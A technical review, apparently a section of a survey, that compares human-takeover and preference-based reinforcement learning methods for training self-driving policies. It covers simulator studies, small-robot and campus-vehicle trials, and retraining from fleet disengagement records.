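Adding the labels to copying helps, but the labels are nearly useless alone. Cai and colleagues suggest that copying keeps the policy from straying too far from the person's driving. The rejected action also matters. When they discarded it and only copied the person's action in the predicted states, the success rate was just 36 percent.

These tests cannot show whether the coloured dots help people, because they used a program, which doesn't look at the display. Cai and colleagues argue that the display saves supervisors from constantly guessing what the car will do next. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants how demanding the task was. It would be useful to compare training with the display on and off, using the same method and the same people.

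The prediction is also harder outside the simulator. Cai and colleagues tried a version that models only the learner's car and assumes all other traffic stands still. It reached 78 percent with the simulated supervisor, so the simplification did little harm in MetaDrive. But an oncoming car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres during the one-second prediction, and a supervisor on a narrow road might reasonably distrust a green path that doesn't account for that movement.

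### The same method in three papers

HACO appears in all three papers, with very different results:

| Study | Input device | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | HACO's test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Steering wheel | 30,000 | 28% | 83% |
| Peng and colleagues | Steering wheel | 40,000 | 53% | 36% |
| Peng and colleagues | Keyboard | 40,000 | 48% | 14% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gamepad | 40,000 | 71% | 0% |
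| Cai and colleagues | Gamepad or keyboard | 10,000 | 63% | 11% |

The short training explains some of the 11 percent, because the original sessions were three times as long. It can't explain the results of Peng and colleagues, because they trained for longer than Li and colleagues did and picked the best checkpoint.

The input device explains part of the rest. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limits, and HACO sets no ceiling on the proxy value, so the scores of extreme actions can keep rising. PVP, which uses targets of +1 and −1, reached 92 percent with the same device. However, HACO reached only 36 percent even with a wheel. In CARLA, where participants also used a wheel, PVP's success fell from 73 to 27 percent when Peng and colleagues replaced its scoring rule with an unbounded one like HACO's. The missing ceiling therefore seems to reduce success even without a gamepad.

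The settings had also changed. For HACO in MetaDrive, Li and colleagues list training batches of 1,024 steps and a learning rate of 0.0001, while Peng and colleagues list batches of 128 and a rate of 0.0003. Either change could matter because the method is so sensitive, but neither paper tests them separately.

With the wheel, the person in the later study drove almost twice as large a share of the steps. This could have caused the poor result or resulted from it, because a worse policy needs more takeovers. The spread between Li and colleagues' three runs was only 4 points, which would be reassuring if they used three different supervisors, but much less so if one person supervised all three. Peng and colleagues give no spread for HACO, which by their own reporting rule means they ran it only once.

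Results for other methods also varied between the papers. IWR completed 64 percent of test trips in the first paper, 47 percent in the second and 23 percent in the third, with less training each time. The ranking of the methods also changed, as HACO beat IWR in the first paper but lost to it in the other two.

Li and Peng worked on both the HACO and the PVP papers, so carelessness with an unfamiliar method is unlikely to explain HACO's drop, although they did have a new method to promote the second time. Most likely, HACO can work well, but only within a narrow range of devices, settings and supervising styles. The headline figures for PVP and PPL also come from the teams that designed those methods, and a similar drop would not be surprising if other groups tried them.

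### How much the supervisor's skill matters

With so few participants, none of these experiments can separate a good method from a good supervisor. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, the journal version of the 40-participant study mentioned earlier, had many more people and a method designed to tolerate unskilled ones. Their learner has a programmed reward, so it can estimate whether the person's action was better than its own. The strength with which it copies a correction is

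w = λᵏ × (max[exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy)), 1] − 1).

If the person's action has an estimated value 0.5 higher than the policy's, the part in brackets is e^0.5 − 1, or about 0.65. If the person's action has a lower estimated value, the part in brackets is 0 and the learner does not copy the action. The factor λ is slightly below 1 and k counts training episodes, so human guidance has less influence as training continues.

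Wu and colleagues conclude that their method improves training without requiring participants to have particular expertise or experience. That conclusion does not apply to HACO or PVP, which have no reward to check the person's actions against. Peng and colleagues assume that the person always demonstrates the desired action, and warn that poor driving damages what the policy learns. Even with a reward, the check is weakest at the start of training, when the learner's value estimates are least reliable and λᵏ is largest, so a clumsy correction could still get a high weight.

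A direct comparison of skill comes from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*. They started with existing driving policies, including LMDrive, which follows spoken-style instructions using a large language model. People watched these policies drive in CARLA and corrected them through a keyboard. A small network then learned both the corrections and the probability P that a takeover was needed. The car's final action is a blend:

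P × (learned human action) + (1 − P) × (original policy's action).

This method is imitation learning and uses no value estimates. Shi and colleagues measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for obeying the rules. LMDrive's score rose from 27.0 to 35.6 on long routes and from 50.4 to 64.0 on short ones.

When Shi and colleagues split the supervisors into experienced and inexperienced drivers, the scores differed by only 2 to 3 percent. On long routes, the experienced group's corrections produced a score of 35.6 and the inexperienced group's 34.5. Shi and colleagues think the task was easy, because most people can see that a car is turning the wrong way and steer it back. Supervisors also had less scope to differ in their timing, because a rule based partly on the distance to obstacles and the deviation from the planned path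 triggered takeovers. The small gap is good evidence that correcting obvious errors takes little driving experience, but much weaker evidence about how much experience it takes to notice a subtle danger early.

The amount of guidance made a larger difference:

| Maximum frames of human intervention | Driving score, long routes | Driving score, short routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 50.4 |
| 1,500 | 26.5 | 48.6 |
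| 3,000 | 30.7 | 53.9 |
| 4,500 | 33.9 | 55.8 |
| No limit | 35.6 | 64.0 |

With only 1,500 frames of human help, the smallest amount, the policy did slightly worse than with none. On long routes, the share of the route completed fell from 47 to 35 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that so few examples gave the network a poor estimate of when takeovers were needed, so it interfered at the wrong moments. On the shortest routes, though, 1,500 frames did help. A project with a small budget for human time should therefore compare the corrected policy with the original before using it.

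Shi and colleagues also report fewer traffic violations, but on long routes the rule-obeying factor fell for all three of the policies they tried to improve, from 0.72 to 0.65 for LMDrive. The combined driving score obscures this decline because it still rose as the cars got further along their routes. That is a questionable trade for safety-critical transport.

### Jittery driving and stressed supervisors

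HACO's entropy term encourages the policy to vary its actions. At ten decisions a second, this random variation makes the steering twitch, and the supervisor has to work out whether each twitch is harmless or the start of a swerve. Peng and colleagues therefore gave PVP a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

In CARLA, the person had to drive for 12,300 of 24,000 steps with a random version of PVP, compared with 6,600 with the deterministic version. The random version had a success rate of 20 percent, compared with 73 percent for the deterministic one. Participants said the car oscillated so often that they struggled to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. This suggests that oscillation also makes the training data worse, since people will sometimes take over in response to a harmless movement and sometimes take over too late.

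Making HACO deterministic did not improve its success rate in CARLA, which was 20 percent without the randomness and 40 percent with it, in what appear to be single runs. Randomness may not be the only cause of HACO's jitter. When Peng and colleagues ran saved HACO policies on a straight road, where the steering should stay close to zero, the steering became less stable as training went on.

Five college students, all of whom had a driving licence and had played video games, rated the methods from 1 to 5. The order of the experiments was random. On the stress question, a higher score means a more relaxed supervisor.

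| Method | Stress (5 = most relaxed) | Matched the person's intentions | Learned and performed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Human-Gated DAgger | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| IWR | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| PVP | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The gap between HACO and PVP is large even with only five participants. The gap between IWR and PVP is too small to mean much, so the claim that PVP is the least stressful method is weak. The questionnaire also listed having to re-teach the car as an example of what makes supervision tiring, so a policy that learns quickly would score well on stress even if it jittered a little.

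No session lasted more than an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours between sessions. The ratings therefore measure how irritating each method was over a short period, and provide little evidence of how well someone would supervise it at the end of a working day.

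## Experiments that ration or replace human feedback

In the experiments so far, someone had to watch the car the whole time, even when they drove for only a quarter of the time. Researchers have tried to reduce this effort by letting the learner ask for help, letting a program overrule poor corrections, and collecting judgements on stretches of driving after they are finished. In some of these experiments, a program gives the feedback and no person takes part.

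### Learners that ask for help

To determine when a learner should hand control to an expert, EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of a policy on the same data and measures how much their actions differ. For example, the learner keeps control if five copies all propose steering angles between 2 and 3 degrees, but the expert drives if the angles range from −10 to 15 degrees. The full rule also compares the learner's action with the expert's, which requires an expert action at every step, so only the disagreement test can work without constant supervision.

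ThriftyDAgger requests human help in states that are novel or risky, and sets its thresholds to stay within a budget of requests. Risk is the estimated chance that the learner will fail at the task. It can be high in a familiar place, such as a short slip road where the learner has often failed to merge. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (2025) learns its rule for requesting help. It gives a high score to states where the learner's action differs from the expert's, and requests help when the score is high. The score falls as the learner's actions come to match the expert's.

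All of these rules can fail when the learner is confidently wrong. Suppose the training data contain no lane closed off by cones, and all five copies of the policy would drive straight on. Because they agree, the learner doesn't ask for help. A risk estimate may be just as wrong if the learner has never hit a cone, and so may a learned request rule if no expert ever stepped in near one. When a supervisor is watching and doesn't intervene, that is at least weak evidence that the action was acceptable, but the absence of a request is weaker evidence because nobody was watching.

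*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tests SPARQ, a method that requests human feedback based on the learner's recent results rather than its uncertainty. SPARQ requests feedback when results worsen by more than a set amount or fail to improve for a set number of steps. It then waits before making another request, and stops once a fixed budget runs out. It would therefore request feedback when a confident learner's mistake lowers its score, but not when a car gains time by following too closely, because the score would not fall.

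They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube, not on a vehicle.

| When the learner asked | Final success rate | Share of request budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the requests compared with constant asking, but so did asking at random, so the experiment gives no reason yet to prefer SPARQ to random requests. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was easy enough for help to be useful at almost any moment. The program received the cube's position and had to output a position for the gripper, so it had little to learn beyond moving the gripper to the cube. They argue that SPARQ spreads its requests more evenly, but leave tests with several random seeds to future work. They describe no human participants and did not compare SPARQ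 with any method based on uncertainty or risk.

Random requests also have the advantage of not depending on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. If a learner is confidently wrong in 1 percent of steps and requests feedback at random in 5 percent, it will make a request during a mistake about once every 2,000 steps, or every 200 seconds at ten decisions a second. That is often enough to get the mistake into the training data, but far too rarely to prevent a crash. A learner could sensibly request feedback both when its estimated uncertainty is high and occasionally at random.

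### Overruling poor corrections

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the supervisor but let a program overrule bad corrections. Their method, PE-RLHF, adds a physics-based driver model to the HACO approach. One part of the model controls speed:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^η − (s* / s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap. The exponent η sets how sharply acceleration falls near the desired speed. If the gap is half of s*, the last term is 4, and the car brakes at three times a or more. Another part changes lanes when the car's gain, with some allowance for the effect on drivers behind, exceeds a threshold.

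When the person takes over, a group of neural networks estimates the value of the person's action and of the model's. The car carries out the person's action only if its estimated value exceeds that of the model's action by at least a small margin. Otherwise, the car carries out the model's action. In either case, the learner treats the action the car took as the correction.

The poor guidance in this study came from real people. Experienced supervisors had driven for at least 20 hours in MetaDrive, and amateurs for less than one hour. Each combination had three runs of 30,000 steps.

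| Method and supervisor | Steps under takeover | Safety violations in training | Test success | Violations per test trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, experienced | 31% | 37 | 82% | 1.45 |
| HACO, amateur | 48% | 166 | 75% | 1.88 |
| PE-RLHF, experienced | 26% | 17 | 85% | 0.47 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur | 29% | 35 | 83% | 0.77 |

For experienced supervisors, the 3-point difference in success rate is smaller than the 4- to 6-point spread between runs, but the amateurs' 8-point gain is larger. The driver model's main benefit was safety during training, where it cut the amateurs' violations by almost four fifths. HACO's 82 percent is close to the 83 percent that Li and colleagues first reported, so the very low scores in the two later papers seem more likely to come from changed settings than from a fault in the original experiment.

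The amateurs contributed less to these results than it appears from the table. Huang and colleagues tracked how often the car carried out the person's action during a takeover. For experienced supervisors, the share stayed around 60 to 70 percent. For amateurs, it started at a similar level but fell almost to zero by step 25,000. From then on, amateurs still chose when to take over, but the car almost always carried out the driver model's action instead of theirs. Huang and colleagues suggest that fatigue or inconsistency made the amateurs' driving worse. That may be right, although amateurs might have been expected to improve with practice. The amateurs' driving was also assessed only by the value estimate, and an error in that estimate would look the same as worse driving.

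Huang and colleagues prove that the combined guidance is at least as good as the driver model alone. The proof assumes that the value estimates pick the better action, and it covers the corrections but not the policy that learns from them. The guarantee is also weak, because the driver model completed only 31 percent of test trips on its own. It tends to get stuck behind broken-down vehicles and traffic cones.

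The value estimates require a person to drive for a warm-up period before training starts, and Huang and colleagues settled on 10,000 steps. They report that the supervisor then drove for 7,860 steps, a figure too small to include the warm-up. Together, that makes almost 18,000 steps, about twice the 9,210 that HACO needed. The warm-up also relies on high-quality demonstrations and a programmed reward, although the learner itself never receives one.

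In one further run, Huang and colleagues had the supervisor take over less often, and the success rate fell from 85 to 58 percent. Simply asking a supervisor to intervene less is therefore a risky way to save effort.

### How a comparison changes a policy

Preference labels avoid the need for someone to be at the controls. Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. On path A, the car waits until the cyclist has passed. On path B, it pulls out and squeezes between the two. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives the probability that a judge prefers A, based on the total reward R of each path:

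P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

If a reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, the predicted probability that the judge picks A is 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. The training loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the judge's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. A program adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss over many pairs, then uses the model's rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning.

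*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the reward model. Imagine a policy that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually one that copies human drivers. For the best such policy, the reward of a path equals β × log(π / π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every path in that situation. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give the path, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves

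loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]).

This is the preference loss from PPL with a reference policy added. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 10 percent and B 40 percent, perhaps because many of the recorded drivers squeezed past. Training starts from the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.58 if training raises A to 30 percent and cuts B to 10 percent.

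The loss measures change from the reference, so a lower loss does not mean the car will take the preferred path. If A rises to 20 percent while B stays at 40, the loss falls to 0.66, but the car is still most likely to squeeze past. The loss can also fall when the preferred path becomes less likely. With A at 5 percent and B at 4, the loss is 0.62, and the policy has moved 41 percentage points of probability to paths that nobody compared. Designers therefore often add a term that keeps the policy close to its earlier training.

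### Who makes the comparison

A person, a rule, a general-purpose model or a critic trained on people's choices could label the cyclist example, and their labels might differ.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, used a rule. Their labels rely on the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded road scenes:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

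Each part lies between 0 and 1, and a zero for either of the first two makes the whole score 0. In an invented example, path A gets 0.2 for progress and 1 for everything else, which the formula turns into a score of 0.67. Path B stays just clear of a collision course, so it can get 1 for every part and score 1 overall. The formula has no term for how much room the car leaves a cyclist, so it would rank path B higher even though most people would probably reject it.

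DriveDPO's policy chooses among 8,192 four-second paths, which come from clusters of human driving. The first stage of training raises the probability of paths that score well and stay close to what the human driver did. The DPO stage then samples 1,024 paths in each scene. The preferred path is the one that best combines a high score with closeness to the human driver's path. The rejected path is the one closest to the human driver's among those with a score below 0.3. It looks like human driving but is unsafe, for example because a slight deviation during overtaking takes the car out of its lane.

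| Training in DriveDPO | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human paths only | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO on the best and worst paths | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO with human-like rejected paths | 90.0 |
| Recorded human drivers | 94.8 |

The choice of rejected path mattered about as much as DPO itself. Human driving also improved safety. The collision part of the score rose from 95.3 with the rule alone to 97.9 when the policy also learned from human paths.

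The labels and the evaluation both use the same score, so part of the gain may only reflect a policy that has learned what the score rewards. The human drivers lost points almost entirely on progress, where they averaged 87.5, so a policy could beat them just by driving further in the four seconds. NAVSIM is also not a full closed-loop test, because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

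Shang and colleagues also tested DriveDPO on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. It completed 30.6 percent of them, compared with 30.0 percent for the best rival they tested, a difference of about one route. They did not run this test without the DPO stage, so it is unclear whether the preference labels helped there. They also did not report how often people would choose the same paths as the rule, though they acknowledge that a fixed score cannot capture every risk.

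A *vision-language model*, trained on images and text, might notice that a car passed too close. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes VL-DPO, which uses such a model to generate preference pairs from a policy's driving, reducing the need for human annotators. In DriveCritic, people compare pairs of behaviours, and a vision-language model trained on their choices can then judge new driving. Takeovers can also supply pairs, as the next section describes. Yang and colleagues caution that preference training may bring little improvement if the pairs don't involve real trade-offs, such as comfort against safety.

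The usefulness of these automatic judges depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80 percent of pairs. If its errors are random, the policy needs more labels but can still learn the right preference. If they all involve narrow gaps, the policy will learn to pass cyclists too closely, and more labels will only reinforce this. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish these cases, so a developer would need a separate rate for each kind of situation. At 15 seconds per pair, one person can check 200 pairs from one kind of situation in 50 minutes. If the judge agreed on 80 percent of them, the true rate would be within about 6 points of that.

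### Safety labels and reasons

A judge can also be torn when one answer has to cover both speed and safety, because the path segment that does the task better may seem dangerous. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore separate the two questions. For each pair of segments, the judge chooses the one that did the task better and labels each as safe or unsafe.

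Their method, PreSa, gives every stretch a score based on how much more likely the policy is to drive that way than the reference policy, much as DPO does. It then minimises the preference loss on the condition that

average probability that the scores match the safety labels ≥ δ.

If the policy falls short of δ, training gives the safety labels more weight. In a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, below the limit of 1, and reduced the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. Because the condition applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still get some of the worst stretches wrong.

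Gong and colleagues also proved that, with enough safety labels, a policy's score on those labels will be close to its true average. The proof covers new stretches from the same source as the training data, but not the distribution shift that a new policy causes. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe in use.

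The PreSa study collected real human feedback for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Evaluators who did not know which method had produced each drive judged 85 percent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77 percent for a policy trained on one overall preference per pair and 63 percent for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that learns separate reward and cost models. With about 60 drives per method, the gap between 85 and 77 percent is roughly five drives and could easily be due to chance. PreSa also received three judgements per pair instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show whether separate questions make better use of a judge's time.

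Users can also add information by giving reasons for their preferences. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) first train a simulator on recorded driving in a car-racing game. A user drives in the simulator for a few minutes and deliberately visits unsafe states, which is harmless there. The user then compares pairs of clips from these drives and picks a reason from a short list: a collision with another car, a pothole, grass, or anything else.

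The reason for a preference changes the reward model's target. In one suggested setting, the target probability is 1 if the preferred clip won on safety and 0.75 if it won for another reason, such as speed. When the model's prediction is 0.5, a safety label therefore pushes it up twice as strongly as another label would. Once the prediction reaches 0.75, only a safety label raises it further. In the version with a single safety reason, though, two unsafe clips count as equal, so comparing a car that touches the grass with one that leaves the track completely trains the model to reward both clips equally.

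In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that users' reasons could make the car safer or shift its caution towards the hazards ranked as most serious. They note that this can worsen performance or other aspects of safety. The designer sets the weights, so a preference for avoiding potholes over grass may be the designer's rather than the user's.

### Simulated supervisors

Developers use simulated supervisors mainly because someone comparing ten versions of a method may not be able to find people to supervise all of them. Simulated supervisors can also repeat a session exactly and run at any hour. PPL's results with people and with a program were fairly close, at 76 and 81 percent, but one such match is weak evidence about other methods.

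For its main benchmarks, PreSa used 10,000 pairs of trajectory segments and computed the labels from recorded rewards and safety costs. Labeling them by hand would have taken about 42 hours at 15 seconds a pair. The computed labels are based on the same rewards and costs later used to evaluate the policy, and they don't vary with fatigue as a person's can. This kind of experiment tests whether a method can recover a known objective from comparisons. It is a sensible first test because a method that fails it is unlikely to do better with people, but it doesn't show how the method copes with late reactions, changing standards or judges who disagree.

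Researchers cannot always use simulated judges. Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people partly because the game's built-in reward does not apply to the states in their learned simulator. Researchers could make a simulated supervisor more realistic by adding delays and missed faults, but they would need to measure real supervisors to know how many to add.

### Fewer minutes, fewer labels or no people

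Needing fewer labels does not always save human time. A learner that requests help in 5 percent of steps, at ten steps a second, does so every two seconds on average, so the person can't do anything else in between. Fewer requests save time only if they come in longer blocks or if one person can serve several learners. Even with several learners, requests can overlap. Suppose ten cars each need help 5 percent of the time, independently of one another. When one car needs help, at least one other will need it too in 37 percent of cases, though in a simulator a car can wait its turn.

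Huang and colleagues report that PE-RLHF used 74 percent less training data than ordinary reinforcement learning and trained in one hour instead of more than 30, but these comparisons mix different quantities. The number of training steps fell by 97 percent, from a million to 30,000. The 74 percent seems to be the share of steps in which the person was not driving, although they still had to watch. The more than 30 hours of ordinary training were computer time with nobody present, so human time rose from zero to an hour, plus the warm-up.

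People can label preferences at a desk, but this doesn't necessarily reduce their work. Forty-two hours of comparisons is about 50 times as long as one of Li and colleagues' takeover sessions.

DriveDPO learns from recordings of human driving but needs no further human feedback, because a rule assigns every label. Its score of 90.0 is evidence about that rule and about DPO as a training method, but it doesn't measure whether people would agree with the labels.

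## Training on real vehicles and on takeover records from test fleets

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used takeovers to train a real car several years before most of the simulator studies above. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, they taught a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram two-seat electric car, to stay in its lane on 250 metres of private road. The policy used the image from one forward-facing camera and the car's current speed and steering angle to choose a new steering angle and target speed. Its reward was the car's forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the policy learned to drive as far as possible before a takeover.

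A takeover only stopped the reward, much as in RLIF, and the program did not copy the driver's corrections. But a parked car received no reward under this scheme, so the program could not score well by standing still.

The best run, which used a compressed version of the camera image, took 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training. The car covered 195.5 metres in training and then drove the full 250-metre road without a takeover. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed led to 11 takeovers over the same distance. Even at 5 km/h, a car covers 195.5 metres in under two and a half minutes, so most of the 15 minutes was spent on computation and on returning the car to its lane. Without compression, the best run took 37 minutes of training and needed one takeover in the test.

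Kendall and colleagues report only the best run of each version, so the results show that a car can learn this way but not how reliably. Episodes also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

The safety driver could also cancel an episode with an "undo" command, which restored the policy to its state before the episode. This was for takeovers that were not the policy's fault, such as when another driver wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues expected their reward to become less useful as the policy improved, because rare interruptions provide little information about the policy's remaining faults.

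### Two trials from 2025

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved PVP from the simulator to two small robots. PVP scores corrections +1 and rejected actions −1. The other trial, in *From Learning to Mastery*, used a larger vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals.

| | Kendall and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | *From Learning to Mastery* |
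|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Two-seat electric car | Wheeled delivery robot and four-legged robot | Research vehicle with a driver |
| Place | Private road | 20-metre corridor and empty car park | University campus roads |
| Speed | Up to 10 km/h | Not reported | Not reported |
| Number of supervisors | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Training time | 15 minutes | 15 minutes per experiment, about 7 of them supervised | Over two hours |
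| Takeovers in training | At most 11 | Not reported | Shown only as a curve |
| Test result | 250 metres without a takeover | 80 to 100 percent success, depending on the task | Completed the training route; number of attempts not reported |

In the corridor, the delivery robot had to get past obstacles and people using only colour and depth images. In the car park, both robots had to follow a walking person at about four metres. A supervisor corrected them with a joystick for 2,000 steps, at five steps a second. The method also added a term to PVP that trains the robot to copy the supervisor's actions directly.

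For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained a policy to copy about 2,000 steps of human driving. It got down an empty corridor in 25 percent of trials, while the policy trained with takeovers succeeded every time. The policy trained by copying tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. The difference was largest when a four-legged robot had to follow a person who walked off sharply to one side, which never happened in training. The robot kept up in all 20 trials after takeover training and in none after copying. These results from physical machines are good evidence that takeovers supply examples of recovery that are missing from ordinary demonstrations.

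These small-robot trials are much weaker evidence about safety. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The delivery robot failed 3 of its 20 trials with stationary obstacles. A small robot in a corridor can also make mistakes during training that nobody would allow a car to make.

The trial in *From Learning to Mastery* came closer to ordinary traffic, with the vehicle driving on the campus roads of Tianjin University among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. A separate system detected obstacles and turned them into 240 distance readings like those in MetaDrive, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images. The policy also received the next 30 points on the route. The driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

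The method in this trial, H-DSAC, extends PVP by giving each action a mean score Q and a standard deviation σ. A correction pulls the score of the person's action towards +1 with a strength proportional to

(1 − Q) / σ².

If Q is 0.5, the pull is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 0.5 when σ is 1. A single correction therefore changes the score less where the learner predicts a wide spread of outcomes.

Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second. The paper gives the duration as about two hours, but these figures imply almost 2 hours and 50 minutes. The driver took over often during the first 10,000 steps and less often by step 40,000. Takeovers rose again at around step 50,000, when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles made the driving harder. They had fallen by step 60,000, and from step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route alone. The temporary rise shows that takeovers had dropped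 earlier partly because the road was easy.

In tests on a second campus route, the vehicle steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. The paper gives no success rate for these manoeuvres. The team tested only H-DSAC on the vehicle, so the trial doesn't show whether it works better there than plain PVP.

The team compared PVP and H-DSAC in MetaDrive, where PVP completed 80 percent of test trips over three runs and H-DSAC 83 percent. That difference is too small to matter, but H-DSAC had about half as many crashes per test trip. The PVP result is also valuable because the team did not design PVP. It is close to the original 86 percent, whereas HACO did much worse in two later papers.

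### Controllers trained before they reach the road

All three vehicles learned far from fast, dense traffic. Another approach is to finish training the controller first and have people supervise it only once it is in use. In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium led by several universities, put 100 partially automated cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee, during five morning rush hours.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that some of the trial's controllers were built from mathematical models and others were developed with AI tools. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) identifies the latter as reinforcement learning controllers and calls the trial the largest field test of automated vehicles intended to smooth traffic flow. It also describes related work in which controllers were trained directly on recorded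 vehicle movements, which avoids the tedious calibration of a traffic simulator, and then run on a motorway.

The trial used a stretch of road with a permanent system of 276 cameras, which cover 4.2 miles and record the paths of individual vehicles (*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, 2025). Researchers can therefore measure what happens to the surrounding traffic as well as to the test cars. But traffic varies from morning to morning, and the team tried several controllers in five days, so it would be hard to attribute any change in flow to the learned controllers.

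The trial shows that learned controllers can run in real rush-hour traffic while drivers watch. A takeover in a design like this protects the people in the car but doesn't change the controller, so the trial provides no evidence about learning from takeovers.

### What a disengagement can mean

Companies that test automated vehicles already log disengagements. Engineers could use these records as training data at little extra cost if they knew what each disengagement meant.

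*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why this is difficult. A learned planner drove a car along the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator at the wheel. The operator was there to stop unsafe behaviour, but also had to take over in situations the system was not built for, such as construction zones, bus stops and giving way to emergency vehicles.

| | Distance driven by the system | Distance driven by the operator | Takeovers for undesired behaviour |
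|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety filter | 8.8 of 11 miles | 20% | 2 |
| With safety filter | 6.9 of 8.5 miles | 19% | 0 |

Takeovers for undesired behaviour fell from two in the first test to zero in the second, but the operator drove almost the same share of the distance in both. A learner that treated every takeover as a fault would mostly learn the locations of construction zones and bus stops.

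Drivers also take over as a precaution, because the ride is uncomfortable, or because they feel like driving. If the driver was only being cautious, retraining could make a good policy overly cautious. Sometimes the policy responds appropriately to wrong information, for example when the detection system has missed an object on the road, and retraining the policy would not fix the source of the error. Even when the policy is at fault, its mistake may have come several seconds before the takeover, so the last action before the driver stepped in may be the wrong one to correct.

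Kendall and colleagues dealt with this by letting the driver cancel an episode immediately. Engineers using fleet records usually have to work out the reason for a takeover afterwards.

### Looking for the reason in the traffic

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 2,843 disengagements during tests of automated vehicles in Beijing and Guangzhou. Its program looks for road users whose behavior was rare in the policy's training. A prediction model first learns how road users moved in the policy's training history, then generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead for each road user in a disengagement record. The program counts the actual position as unfamiliar if its probability was below 0.01 percent.

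The program searches the record for the first unfamiliar movement before the takeover. In one example, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up, so the program marked that moment as the start of the reason for the takeover. If the program finds no unfamiliar movement, it classes the disengagement as casual and discards it.

This assumes that policies fail only in unfamiliar traffic. If a policy brakes too late behind an ordinary queue, the program would discard the fault because the surrounding traffic moved normally.

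Retraining uses a simulation that begins when the road users who caused the takeover appear in the record. In some episodes they repeat what they did on the road. In others they react to the car earlier, so the dangerous behaviour probably doesn't happen. Mixing the two kinds of episode should keep the policy from treating every pedestrian as someone about to run into the road.

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a vehicle cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5 percent of these cases and tested on all of them. The car passed a case if it neither crashed nor got stuck.

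| Retraining method | Rushing across: crashed / stuck / passed | Cutting in: crashed / stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the record | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Random starting point | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

Finding the right starting point clearly helped. When Zhou and colleagues started the simulation at the moment of takeover instead, the policy barely improved, which supports the idea that the trouble had begun earlier. But all of these tests took place in CARLA, and Zhou and colleagues did not put the retrained policy back on the road. The policy still got stuck in more than one in ten difficult situations, so a taxi using it would need a lot of help.

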